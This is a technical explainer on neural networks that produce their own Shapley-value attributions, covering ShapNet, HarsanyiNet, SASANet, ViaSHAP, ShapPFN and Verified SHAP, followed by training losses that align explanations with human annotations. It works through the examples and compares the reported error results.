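The guarantee is exact because the model is restricted. With modules on pairs, a Shallow ShapNet is a generalised additive model with two-feature interaction terms, so it cannot represent a function such as x₁x₂x₃. Larger modules would allow larger interactions, but each additional feature doubles the computation per module. Covering every pair takes 120 modules for 16 features and 306,936 for the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image.

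### The Deep ShapNet and its wiring

A Deep ShapNet uses the slots of one layer as the input features of the next. The first layer uses reference values that suit the data. Every later layer uses references of zero, so a slot counts as absent when it contains no attribution. The network sums the last layer's slots for each class to get the class scores. These slots are the explanation of the prediction, and the slots of earlier layers are the layer-wise attributions.

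Stacking layers lets modules with few inputs represent interactions among many features. A module that computes x₁x₂ puts half of the product in slot 1. If a second-layer module multiplies slot 1 by a slot that contains x₃, the result depends on all three features, even though no module has more than two inputs.

For most of their models on tabular data, Wang and colleagues split the slots of each layer into separate pairs and change the pairs from layer to layer. The pattern is called a butterfly, after the crossing lines in diagrams of the fast Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing algorithm. The first stage pairs neighbouring features, and the distance between partners doubles at each later stage. With 16 features, feature 1 is paired with features 2, 3, 5 and 9 in turn.

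| Stage | Partner of slot 1 | Features that can affect slot 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slot 2 | 1–2 |
| 2 | Slot 3 | 1–4 |
| 3 | Slot 5 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Slot 9 | 1–16 |

With 16 features, each stage has 8 modules, so four stages have 32, whereas a single layer covering all pairs would need 120. In general, d features need (d/2) × log₂ d modules when d is a power of 2. Wang and colleagues handle other numbers of features by adding dummy features fixed at zero. Their model for Breast Cancer Wisconsin, a diagnostic data set with 30 features, has two dummy features and five stages.

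Because every module has two inputs, the network needs about four times as much computation as the same functions would without Shapley values. In a table, the order of the columns, which is often arbitrary, determines which features the network combines early. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the butterfly is the best arrangement, and they suggest that developers could use prior knowledge to choose the pairs, or start with too many modules and remove the unimportant ones during training.

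### The version for images

For images, Wang and colleagues adapt the convolutional layer. An ordinary convolutional layer cuts the image into small overlapping patches, multiplies each patch by the filter weights and puts the results back into a grid. Their version replaces the multiplication with Shapley modules. A module treats the pixels in a patch as features and returns one list of attributions per pixel. The layer then puts each list at its pixel's position and adds the lists where patches overlap.

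The ShapNet keeps the full grid because shrinking it, as image networks often do, would merge the slots of different pixels. Instead, it spreads the pixels of each patch further apart in later layers, a technique called dilated or à-trous convolution. The spacing grows from 1 to 13 over seven layers. The function inside each module is one set of weighted sums followed by LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. A slot has 128 channels in the hidden layers and 10 in the last.

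The choice of reference matters for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, because the background is black. With a black reference, missingness would force the attribution of every background pixel to zero, but empty space is sometimes evidence. The gap on the left side of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8. Wang and colleagues normalise the images so that zero corresponds to the average brightness of the data set, then use zero as the reference, which allows black pixels to count for or against a class.

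In the layer-wise maps, attributions become more detailed from one layer to the next. The earliest maps consist of visible blocks, which Wang and colleagues explain by the small neighbourhoods of the first two layers. Where neighbouring pixels all have the same value, the modules repeat the same pattern.

### Guarantees of the deep version

Wang and colleagues prove two of the three Shapley properties for Deep ShapNets. Local accuracy holds because the network's output is defined as the sum of the last layer's slots. This is a weak guarantee, since any network whose output is a sum of d parts satisfies it, however those parts are computed.

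The proof of missingness goes layer by layer. If feature i is at its reference value, switching it from reference to actual changes nothing, so every first-layer module gives it a Shapley value of zero. Slot i is then zero, which is the reference value for the second layer, so by the same argument it stays at zero through the last layer.

The third property, consistency, has no such proof, and Deep ShapNets can violate it. An example is a network with two features, two layers and all references set to zero. The first layer uses the function from before, f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂, and the second layer squares slot 1 and ignores slot 2. At the input (1, 2), the first layer produces the slots (2, 1). The second layer's function depends only on slot 1, so it gives slot 1 the whole output of 2² = 4, and the network's explanation is (4, 0).

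Computing the exact Shapley values requires switching the original features on and off and running the whole network each time. Slot 1 contains x₁ + x₁x₂/2, because it receives all of the first term of f and half of the second.

| Features present | Network input | Slot 1 after layer one | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
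| Both | (1, 2) | 2 | 4 |

Feature 1 adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 2.5. Feature 2 adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 1.5. The exact values are therefore (2.5, 1.5), not (4, 0). Removing feature 2 cuts the output from 4 to 1, so an attribution of zero wrongly suggests that it played no part in the prediction.

The deep network's attributions violate consistency, as a comparison with a simpler network shows. At the same input, a Shallow ShapNet that computes x₁ + x₁x₂/2 gives feature 2 its exact Shapley value of 0.5. In the shallow network, feature 2 adds 0 when feature 1 is absent and 1 when it is present. In the deep network, feature 2 adds 0 and 3 in the same two cases, so its attribution should be at least 0.5, but it is zero.

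The error can occur without the square. If the second layer passed on slot 1 and discarded slot 2, the network would compute x₁ + x₁x₂/2 and its explanation would be (2, 0), while the exact values are (1.5, 0.5). The linearity lemma does not apply because it covers only linear transformations of the channels that are the same for every slot, and this second layer treats the two slots differently.

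### What an intermediate slot means

The error arises because a slot belongs to one feature but also carries information from that feature's partners. In the example, half of slot 1's value of 2 comes from the interaction with x₂, but the second layer treats the slot as a single unit and credits its whole effect to feature 1. That layer's attributions are exact Shapley values for the slots, not for the original features. *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (Sun, Zhu and Xiong, 2023) describes ShapNet as having layer-wise Shapley attribution but lacking attribution for the model as a whole. This description fits the deep version, but a Shallow ShapNet has only one layer, so its attributions apply to the whole model.

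This also qualifies Wang and colleagues' comparison with LRP, in which they point out that the intermediate explanations of a ShapNet correspond to concrete input features, whereas the hidden units in LRP do not. Each slot has a fixed label, which makes the maps easy to display, but a large value in slot 1 after the fourth butterfly stage may depend on any of the 16 features, and the label doesn't identify which. The explanation is guaranteed to be exact if the earlier layers contain no interactions, because each slot then depends only on its own feature, and switching the slot is the same as switching the feature.

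In the 2020 workshop version, Wang and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could build a model that discriminates against people while its poorly approximated Shapley values conceal the discrimination. The two-layer example shows a simple way this could happen. If feature 2 were a person's gender, the explanation would give it no weight, although the prediction depends on it. An explanation loss that penalised the attribution of feature 2 would have nothing to correct at this input, because that attribution is already zero.

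### Zero slots and skipped computation

The proof of missingness also implies that once a feature's slot is zero in one layer, it is zero in all later layers. Zero is the reference value of every layer after the first, so a zero slot counts as absent, and a module cannot assign credit to an absent input.

This allows the network to skip some computation. If all the slots in a module's active set are zero, the module can only return zeros, so it need not run. If one slot of a pair is zero, the four evaluations reduce to two, since switching that slot makes no difference. Which modules the network can skip depends on the input, whereas ordinary pruning removes the same parts of a network for all inputs.

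Few slots are exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues set a threshold and treat any slot below it as zero, which saves more computation but can change the prediction. An explanation loss that encourages sparse attributions creates more slots near zero, and in their MNIST experiments the network kept almost the same accuracy after most of its slot values were removed. They also propose using the rule to learn which features should interact. Training would start with redundant modules and gradually remove those whose inputs stay near zero, beginning with the last layers so that early mistakes can still be corrected.

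A zero slot does not always mean that the feature is irrelevant. Suppose the first layer computes f(x) = x₁ − x₁x₂ at the input (1, 2), with absent features set to 0. Feature 1 contributes 1 when added before feature 2 and −1 when added after it, so its slot is 0, and slot 2 is −1. If the next layer squares slot 2, the output is 1 and the network's explanation is (0, 1). But slot 2 contains −x₁x₂/2, so the output falls to zero if either feature is absent, and the exact Shapley values are 0.5 each. The positive and negative effects of feature 1 canceled in the first layer and, by the corollary, its attribution stayed at zero in later layers. Even so, skipping modules whose slots are all exactly zero leaves the prediction unchanged.

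### Distance from the exact Shapley values

The examples show that large errors are possible. Wang and colleagues measured how large the errors are in trained networks, using data with few features. For each prediction, they added up the absolute differences between the explanation and the exact Shapley values, then divided the total by the number of features times the sum of the exact values. By this measure, the explanation (4, 0) in the two-feature example has an error of (1.5 + 1.5) / (2 × 4) = 0.375.

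"Shapley Explanation Networks" compares each ShapNet's own explanation with those from DeepSHAP and from KernelSHAP at several sample sizes. KernelSHAP's default for these data is a little over 2,000 samples. The synthetic task has 16 features. All the networks in the table below are trained.

| Network and data | Own explanation | DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP, 77 samples | KernelSHAP, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
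| Deep, synthetic | 0.0050 | 3.71 | 0.0049 | 0.0003 |
| Deep, Yeast | 0.0504 | 0.307 | 0.0147 | 0 |
| Deep, Breast Cancer | 0.0167 | 0.120 | 0.0369 | 0.0041 |
| Shallow, synthetic | 0.00000004 | 3.88 | 0.0041 | 0.0002 |
| Shallow, Yeast | 0.0000002 | 0.516 | 0.0132 | 0 |
| Shallow, Breast Cancer | 0.0001 | 0.058 | 0.0224 | 0.0019 |

The shallow networks' errors are close to the limits of computer arithmetic on two of the three data sets, as expected from the theorem. The error on Breast Cancer is higher, at 0.0001, probably because the values treated as exact are estimates. The data set's thirty features have about a billion subsets, so Wang and colleagues estimated these values using KernelSHAP with 65,536 samples. Because the shallow network is provably exact, its small error suggests that the estimates are accurate enough to judge the other networks.

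For the deep networks, the built-in explanation is much more accurate than DeepSHAP, the other method that avoids sampling, but less accurate than KernelSHAP with enough samples. With the default number of samples, KernelSHAP's error is about a quarter of the built-in explanation's on Breast Cancer and about a sixteenth on the synthetic task. On Yeast, KernelSHAP is already more accurate with 77 samples, and at the default setting it has no error because it can evaluate all 256 subsets of the 8 features. When accuracy matters most, computing Shapley values post hoc with KernelSHAP is therefore the better choice for a Deep ShapNet on a small table. However, the built-in explanation needs no extra evaluations, and training can penalise it directly.

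Wang and colleagues describe the deep explanations as similar to the true Shapley values, but their error measure divides by the number of features, which makes the errors look small. Multiplying by that number gives the total error as a share of the output, which averages about 8% on the synthetic task, 40% on Yeast and 50% on Breast Cancer. These percentages are rough because the measure averages over classes and becomes unstable when an output is close to zero.

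That instability probably explains some odd results for untrained networks. KernelSHAP's average error on deep networks was 1,420 with 77 samples and rose to 213,000 with the default number, although more samples should reduce it. The deep network's own explanation had an average error of about a millionth, but a standard deviation of 0.73. In Deep ShapNets, the error depends on the interactions that the modules compute, and training determines those interactions. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' reason for including untrained networks, which was that the error depends on the explanation method and not on training.

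In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) later tested both versions with the released code and found the same difference between them. The shallow networks had errors below one millionth on five data sets, while the deep networks' errors ranged from 0.127 on Yeast to 0.891 on MNIST. Their error measure does not divide by the output, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.

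### Tests on handwritten digits

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for whole images. According to *Verified SHAP* (2026), they still take so much computation for neural networks that researchers can check estimators only on toy-sized models. *Verified SHAP* offers provable upper and lower bounds as a first step beyond such models. Wang and colleagues instead tested their MNIST explanations by removing pixels. In three tests, they compared the Deep ShapNet's own explanation with input gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP.

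- **Digit flipping.** The aim is to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, devised this test. For each pixel, it subtracts the attribution for the target class from the attribution for the original class. It then erases up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, starting with the largest positive difference. The score is the change in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities.
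- **Removing the least important pixels.** A good explanation should identify pixels whose removal hardly changes the output.
- **Removing the most important pixels.** The score of the predicted class should fall quickly.

The ShapNet explanation did best on the digit-flipping test for all four pairs of digits tested (9 to 1, 4 to 1, 8 to 3 and 8 to 6). With about 1,000 images per pair, the differences from the other methods had t-scores between 28 and 139, where about 2 is normally enough for statistical significance. It also came first when the researchers removed the most important pixels and measured the class score or, in the workshop version, the classifier's accuracy. It came second when they removed the least important pixels.

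That second place deserves some weight because removing the least important pixels has an advantage as a test over removing the most important ones. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proposed this test after finding that removing important pixels creates artificial edges that can confuse a network. For this reason, several explanation methods did little better than random removal on ImageNet. The paper also found that the best way to process an attribution map depends on the test. Ignoring the signs of the attributions worked well for pixel removal on ImageNet but badly for digit flipping, where the sign distinguishes evidence for an 8 from evidence for a 3. A method can therefore outperform another on one test without being more faithful overall.

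The image tests also left out two strong competitors, DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule and KernelSHAP. Wang and colleagues used DeepLIFT's older rescale rule, although the paper that introduced digit flipping had already found that it did worse than RevealCancel. RevealCancel handles positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to Shapley values. For example, it divides min(x₁, x₂) equally between the two inputs, while the rescale rule gives everything to the smaller one. KernelSHAP, which did best on the small data sets, would have been slow but possible to run, since Lundberg and Lee ran it on MNIST with 50,000 samples per image for their own version of the 8-to-3 test.

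Finally, removal tests check the order of the pixels more than the size of their attributions. In the two-layer example, the network's explanation (4, 0) and the exact values (2.5, 1.5) both rank feature 1 first. A test that removes the most important feature would give them the same score, even though the network's explanation assigns no credit to feature 2, whose removal cuts the output by three quarters.

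## Later networks that produce Shapley values with each prediction

Later researchers tried two ways of avoiding ShapNet's trade-off between computing exact attributions and modelling interactions among many features. Some restricted the hidden units so that the attributions stay exact at any depth. Others placed few restrictions on the architecture and trained the network until its attributions came close to its Shapley values.

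### Hidden units that switch off with their inputs

HarsanyiNet, which Chen and colleagues designed, takes the first approach. It uses a different way of writing the Shapley value, which John Harsanyi published in 1963. For a given input, a model's output splits into interactions, one for each set of features. The interaction of a set S is the part of the output that appears when all of S is present and that no smaller set accounts for:

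I(S) = V(S) − Σ I(L)

Here V(S) is the output with only the features in S present, minus the output at the reference input, and the sum runs over every smaller set L inside S. An interaction works like a logical AND, adding its full amount if every feature in S is present and nothing otherwise. Chen and colleagues give the example of a face detector that responds to an eye, a nose and a mouth together. Covering any one of them removes the whole contribution of that pattern.

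Harsanyi proved that splitting each interaction equally among the features involved gives the Shapley values. For the function 2x₁ + x₁x₂ at the input (1, 3), the interactions are 2 for x₁ alone and 3 for the pair, so the Shapley values are 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, as in the background section.

For an ordinary network, finding all 2^d interactions takes as much work as computing the Shapley values directly. HarsanyiNet avoids this because each hidden unit represents a single interaction. A unit must meet two requirements. It may depend only on a fixed set of features, called its receptive field, and it must output zero if any of those features is masked (set to its reference value). The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units in all layers, so the Shapley value of feature i is

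φᵢ = Σ wᵤzᵤ / |Rᵤ|

where the sum runs over every unit u whose receptive field Rᵤ contains i, zᵤ is the unit's value and wᵤ is its weight in the output.

To meet the requirements, each unit selects some units in an earlier layer as its children and computes a weighted sum of their values. It then sets the result to zero if any child is zero, and applies a ReLU. Its receptive field is the union of its children's fields. Masking a feature therefore switches off the first-layer units that use it, then the units that use those, and so on. The network learns which children to select along with its weights. To make training easier, Chen and colleagues replace the hard switch with a smoother function that is also zero whenever a child is zero, so the attributions remain exact.

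Suppose a network takes three features, each with a reference value of zero, and receives the input (1, 1, 3). In the first layer, unit A computes x₁ + x₂ and unit B computes x₂ + x₃. In the second layer, unit C computes A + B. Each unit outputs zero if either of its inputs is zero, and the network outputs A + B + C.

| Unit | Receptive field | Value | Share for x₁ | Share for x₂ | Share for x₃ |
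|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁, x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | x₂, x₃ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output | | 12 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Switching the features on one at a time gives the same values. Feature 1 adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first. When it comes second, it adds 2 after feature 2 and nothing after feature 3. In the two orders where it comes last, it adds 8, raising the output from 4 to 12. The average over the six orders is (0 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 8 + 8) / 6 = 3.

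Unlike a Deep ShapNet, HarsanyiNet keeps track of every feature that a unit depends on, so it can divide C's contribution correctly.

The AND rule also limits what a unit can compute. Unit B adds x₂ and x₃, but if x₂ is masked, B is zero even though x₃ is 3, so the network needs other units to represent the effect of x₃ alone. If a feature's value equals its reference, every unit that depends on it is also zero. A network with M hidden units can represent at most M interactions. Chen and colleagues argue that this is enough in practice, because most of the interactions they measured in ordinary trained networks were close to zero.

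The attributions were compared with exact Shapley values using the root mean squared error. FastSHAP is a post-hoc method that trains a second network to predict the Shapley values of the first. Like DeepSHAP, it needs no sampling when explaining a prediction.

| Data set | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet | DeepSHAP on HarsanyiNet | FastSHAP on HarsanyiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
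| Census, 12 features | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.412 | 0.701 | 0.270 |
| Yeast, 8 features | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.127 | 1.311 | 0.467 |
| TV news, 10 features | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.239 | 0.758 | 0.526 |
| MNIST | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.891 | not reported | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.409 | not reported | not reported |

HarsanyiNet matches the Shallow ShapNet in computing Shapley values with only rounding errors, and it classifies images far more accurately. However, to obtain exact values for comparison on images, the researchers masked only 12 randomly chosen positions and left the rest of the image intact. The image version also takes the output of an ordinary convolutional layer as its input features, so its attributions for CIFAR-10 are exact for positions on a 16-by-16 grid, each combining several neighbouring pixels, rather than for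 individual pixels.

### Learning from random orders

Sun and colleagues found that ShapNet lacked attribution for the whole model, so they designed their own network, SASANet, to provide it. SASANet accepts any number of features, which lets it leave out an absent feature without needing a reference value.

SASANet has two parts. The first receives the features one at a time in a random order and outputs each feature's contribution, which is how much it changes the prediction given the features before it. The second receives all the features at once and outputs one attribution per feature, and these attributions plus a constant sum to the final prediction. Training minimises the squared difference between the second part's attributions and the first part's contributions. The mean of a set of values has the smallest average squared difference from them, so each attribution moves towards the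 feature's average contribution over all orders, which matches the definition of the Shapley value.

However, the first part's prediction for a given set of features might depend on the order in which they arrive, and then the averages would not be the Shapley values of the final output. The first part might also make meaningless predictions for incomplete sets. For example, it could output zero until the last feature arrives, which would give every feature the same Shapley value. SASANet therefore compares the running total with the correct answer after every feature. This trains the total to approach the expected answer given the features so far, which does not depend on their order. Sun and colleagues prove that the attributions then converge to the Shapley values if the network is flexible enough and training reaches the optimum.

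To test this, they estimated the true Shapley values for 1,000 test examples, using 10,000 random feature orders for each. SASANet's root mean squared error was 0.001 on census income data, 0.005 on particle-physics data and 0.033 on credit-card fraud data. KernelSHAP's errors on the same datasets were 0.348, 0.402 and 0.514.

This comparison probably exaggerates KernelSHAP's inaccuracy, because the two methods define an absent feature differently. KernelSHAP fills in absent features with substitute values that may not fit the rest of the example, while SASANet predicts from the remaining features alone. In one physics example, KernelSHAP gave two related features attributions of −6.26 and 6.14, which nearly cancelled, while no SASANet attribution exceeded 0.7. Much of this difference could come from the definitions rather than poor estimation. Like other expectation-based values, SASANet's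 can credit a feature merely because it correlates with a useful one.

Unlike HarsanyiNet's attributions, SASANet's depend on training for their accuracy. Adding large random shifts to the inputs raised the error from 0.005 to 0.113 on the physics data and from 0.033 to 0.082 on the fraud data.

### Matching predictions to partial sums

Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, proposed ViaSHAP, which needs only one network. The network outputs one number per feature for each class, and the sum of these numbers is the class score. Almost any architecture can do this, but without further training the division among the features is arbitrary. ViaSHAP therefore adds an explanation loss:

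explanation loss = average over S of [ f(x_S) − f(r) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]²

Here x_S is the input with every feature outside S masked, r is the reference input and the sum runs over the features in S. The loss is low if the attributions of any group of features add up to what the model predicts from that group alone. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on the full input to get the attributions and the prediction.
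2. Choose a random subset of features, set the others to their reference values and run the network again.
3. Compare the change in the prediction from the reference with the sum of the subset's attributions.
4. Add β times the squared difference to the prediction loss, and update the parameters.

ViaSHAP samples the random subsets using KernelSHAP's weighting, which favours very small and very large subsets. With this weighting, if a fixed model outputs zero at the reference, the Shapley values give the lowest loss of all attributions that add up to the prediction. KernelSHAP solves this fitting problem separately for each prediction, whereas ViaSHAP trains the predictor to solve it. The default settings were β = 10 and 32 subsets per example, but even one subset per example worked well.

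As in a Deep ShapNet, the attributions sum to the prediction by construction. Alkhatib and colleagues prove the other guarantees (missingness, consistency and equality with the Shapley values) only for a model at the global optimum of the explanation loss, and they assume that the loss there is zero. They also give bounds for imperfect training. For example, if the mismatch is at most ε for every subset, a feature with no influence gets an attribution no larger than 2ε.

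A loss of zero requires more than exact Shapley values. For 2x₁ + x₁x₂ at (1, 3), the exact values are 3.5 and 1.5. With only x₁ present, the model's output is 2 but the attribution is 3.5, so the squared difference is 2.25. With only x₂ present, the output is 0 and the attribution is 1.5, which gives 2.25 again. The loss is therefore 2.25. The function 3.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ has the same attributions at this point but a loss of zero.

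More generally, the loss can be zero for every input and subset only if each attribution equals the effect of switching on that feature alone. The model is then a GAM, so the proofs of exactness apply only to models without interactions. A model with interactions can still have attributions close to its Shapley values, but training can reduce the loss either by improving the attributions or by weakening the interactions. Some of the measured accuracy of ViaSHAP's attributions may therefore come from models that have become easier to explain. The attributions became more accurate as β increased, with little change in predictive performance, until training began to fail at values above about 200.

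Alkhatib and colleagues tested ViaSHAP on 25 tabular data sets. They computed the true Shapley values by running unbiased KernelSHAP on each trained model until it converged. The most consistent version of ViaSHAP used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight.

| Version | Median cosine similarity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.886 | 0.466 | 0.971 |
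| Without the final conversion of scores to probabilities | 0.978 | 0.683 | 0.9998 |

Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest attributions and ignores their overall scale. On the Bank32nh data, the better version had a cosine similarity of 0.948, but its rank correlation with the true values was only 0.648, so the order of the less important features was unreliable. R², which also accounts for scale and equals 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.333 to 0.9996, so the explanations are nearly exact on some data sets and poor on others.

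ViaSHAP was still significantly more accurate than FastSHAP when both explained the same ViaSHAP model. The researchers also tested the two methods on CIFAR-10 by removing the half of each image that each method ranked most important. With a ResNet-50, the model's score fell to 0.554 under ViaSHAP's ranking and to 0.778 under FastSHAP's, which suggests ViaSHAP found more of the important regions.

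### The shared limit of Shapley values and additive models

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) examines the connection between Shapley values and additive models. KernelSHAP fits an additive model to the predictions around one input. FastSHAP does the same across all inputs, but the term for one feature may depend on the values of the others. InstaSHAP instead trains a generalised additive model (GAM), in which each term depends only on its own feature or small group of features. During training, it masks random subsets of the features and includes a term in the sum only if none of that term's features are masked.

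A GAM with interactions can divide the same function among its terms in many ways. Masked training selects the division that gives the Shapley values in one forward pass. In tests on synthetic data with ten features, InstaSHAP approximated Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP.

Enouen and Liu also prove that Shapley values can fully describe a model only if it has no interactions. They use the expectation-based definition of absence, under which there are two kinds of interaction. In a bike-rental data set, the effect of the hour depends on the type of day, because people travel at different times on working days and weekends. In a forest data set, altitude and soil type carry overlapping information, because some soils occur only at certain altitudes. Single-feature attributions cannot distinguish the two kinds.

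As a practical test, they suggest training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM predicts as well as the original model, they consider Shapley explanations generally trustworthy for that data set. If it does much worse, they advise caution. On a task with 200 bird species, a convolutional network reached 65.0% accuracy, while a GAM that treated each image patch separately reached 33.2%. Allowing interactions within 3-by-3 blocks of patches raised the GAM's accuracy to 46.8%.

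The gap is good evidence that interactions matter in bird images, although Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better GAM might narrow it. A small gap would be less informative, because a network can use interactions even when a GAM would predict equally well. Failing the test does not make the Shapley values wrong, because they can divide the output correctly without revealing that the features interact. The same is true of HarsanyiNet's final attributions, although its hidden units show which features act together.

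### A model that explains tables it has never seen

A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on many tables. It receives the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training. To explain its own predictions, such a model needs attributions that also work for new tables. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, adapted ViaSHAP's loss for this purpose in their model, ShapPFN.

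ShapPFN keeps the main layers of an existing model, NanoTabPFN, and replaces its output stage. One new component computes a base score from the labelled rows, and another computes a contribution for each feature of the row being predicted. The prediction is the sum of the base score and the contributions. As in ViaSHAP, the loss compares partial sums with predictions on masked inputs. ShapPFN fills in the masked features from other randomly chosen rows, rather than using a fixed reference, and averages the predictions. Sena and Azevedo trained the model on 256,000 synthetic tables with two to five features each.

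They then compared its attributions with KernelSHAP's on 14 real tables with at most ten features. The averages were:

| Version | R² | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the explanation loss | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| Same architecture without the loss | 0.179 | 0.750 | 0.687 |

An additive output stage alone is therefore not enough to produce Shapley values. With the loss, the agreement is impressive on tables that the model never saw in training, some with twice as many features as any synthetic table. ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds on average to explain 50 rows, while KernelSHAP took 610 seconds. KernelSHAP was too slow for wider tables, so the accuracy of ShapPFN's explanations on those is untested.

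The success of random replacement is surprising because a similar method failed for ViaSHAP. When Alkhatib and colleagues filled in masked features from other rows, the predictions became less accurate and, on the Abalone data, the cosine similarity fell from 0.999 to 0.104. ShapPFN's base score may explain the difference. With random replacement, Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. ViaSHAP's default version has no separate constant for that average, so its attributions have to include it.

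### What happens to the hidden layers

ViaSHAP, ShapPFN and SASANet provide only output-level explanations. Their losses constrain the predictions and the final attributions, but not how the earlier layers produce them. Two networks could have identical attributions but very different hidden units, and comparing those units would require a post-hoc method such as layer-wise relevance propagation. A developer can still penalise the attributions during training, because they are ordinary network outputs, but, unlike with a ShapNet, cannot choose the layer at which to apply the penalty.

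HarsanyiNet preserves more of the internal structure. In the three-feature example, it shows that units A, B and C contribute 2, 4 and 6 to the output, but these are only direct contributions. Switching off A would also switch off C, so the output would fall by 8, not 2.

### Provable bounds for ordinary networks

Post-hoc methods have also improved, which weakens the case for redesigning a network just to obtain accurate Shapley values. *Verified SHAP* can handle large groups of feature subsets together to tighten its upper and lower bounds on an ordinary trained network's exact Shapley values until the bounds meet.

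For example, in the function 2x₁ + x₁x₂ at (1, 3), switching on x₁ adds between 2 and 5 across all subsets of the other features, so its Shapley value must lie in that range. The algorithm then splits the subsets into those without x₂ and those with it. x₁ adds exactly 2 in the first group and exactly 5 in the second, and each group has half the total weight, so the value is 3.5.

For a neural network, the algorithm finds such ranges by calculating, layer by layer, bounds on the activations that hold for every subset in a group. It repeatedly splits the groups that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a group that falls within one linear piece needs no further splitting. This can greatly reduce computation, although in the worst case the algorithm still has to examine every subset.

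In tests on tabular data, a standard program that evaluates every subset ran out of memory above 20 features (2²⁰ subsets). *Verified SHAP* computed exact values for up to 25 features, taking a median of 316 seconds at 25. For a data set with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound each value to within 10% of the network's output. For an MNIST image divided into 64 squares, it computed exact values in 34 seconds because the output was constant across many of the 2⁶⁴ subsets.

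These results make it possible to check estimators on larger problems. They confirmed that LeverageSHAP, a newer estimator, is more accurate than KernelSHAP. Exact values could also replace KernelSHAP as the standard for testing models such as ViaSHAP. But the number of features does not reliably predict whether the method will work. The method failed to find tight bounds for three data sets with fewer than 60 features. Its speed also depends on the type of network. On one data set, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a network that used the smooth tanh function.

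## Training losses that compare explanations with human annotations

An explanation loss needs a target, and the most direct way to get one is to have people mark which parts of an input should count. A radiologist can draw a box around an abnormality in an X-ray, and a developer can mark a hospital's stamp in the corner as irrelevant. Training then minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × (mismatch between explanation and annotation)

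Annotations mark either the features a model may use or those it should not. Most of the losses below penalise attribution to forbidden features without constraining which of the permitted ones the model uses.

### One training step

Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on a batch of examples and compute the task loss.
2. Compute an explanation for each annotated example, keeping a record of the operations.
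3. Compare each explanation with its annotation to get the explanation loss.
4. Add λ times the explanation loss to the task loss, and update the parameters to reduce the total.

Examples without annotations contribute only to the task loss. Once training is over, the model needs no annotations to make predictions.

Step 4 takes more computation than usual if the explanation is an input gradient, because the update depends on how that gradient changes with each parameter. Training therefore needs second derivatives, taken once with respect to an input and once with respect to a parameter. The software runs one backward pass to get the explanation and then a second backward pass through the operations of the first.

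A loss on Grad-CAM heat maps also involves second derivatives, because the channel weights are average gradients. Some developers avoid them by treating these weights as constants. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) does this for three transformers but keeps the second derivatives for a convolutional network. Training with the simplified loss can still change the activations that make up the heat map, but it ignores how the parameters affect the channel weights.

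### Right for the right reasons

The best-known loss of this kind comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The annotation is a mask A, with Aᵢ = 1 if feature i should be irrelevant to the example and 0 otherwise. For one example, the explanation loss is

explanation loss = Σᵢ ( Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ )²

where i runs over the features, k runs over the classes and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The total loss also includes the cross-entropy and the usual penalty on squared parameters.

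A logistic model with two features and weights w = (2, 2) gives class 1 the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x₁ + 2x₂)), which is 0.982 at the input (1, 1). The gradient of log p with respect to the input is (1 − p)w, and the gradient of log(1 − p), for the other class, is −pw. Their sum is (1 − 2p)w, or about −1.93 for each feature. If the mask marks feature 2 as forbidden, the explanation loss is 1.93² ≈ 3.72, which adds about 3.72λ to the total loss.

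Suppose class 1 is correct and λ = 1. The derivative of the explanation loss is 3.99 with respect to w₂ and 0.27 with respect to w₁, while the derivative of the cross-entropy is only −0.018 for each. A step of size 0.1 changes the weights from (2, 2) to about (1.97, 1.60), and the explanation loss falls to 2.30. The permitted weight, w₁, also falls slightly because the model can reduce this loss by becoming less confident.

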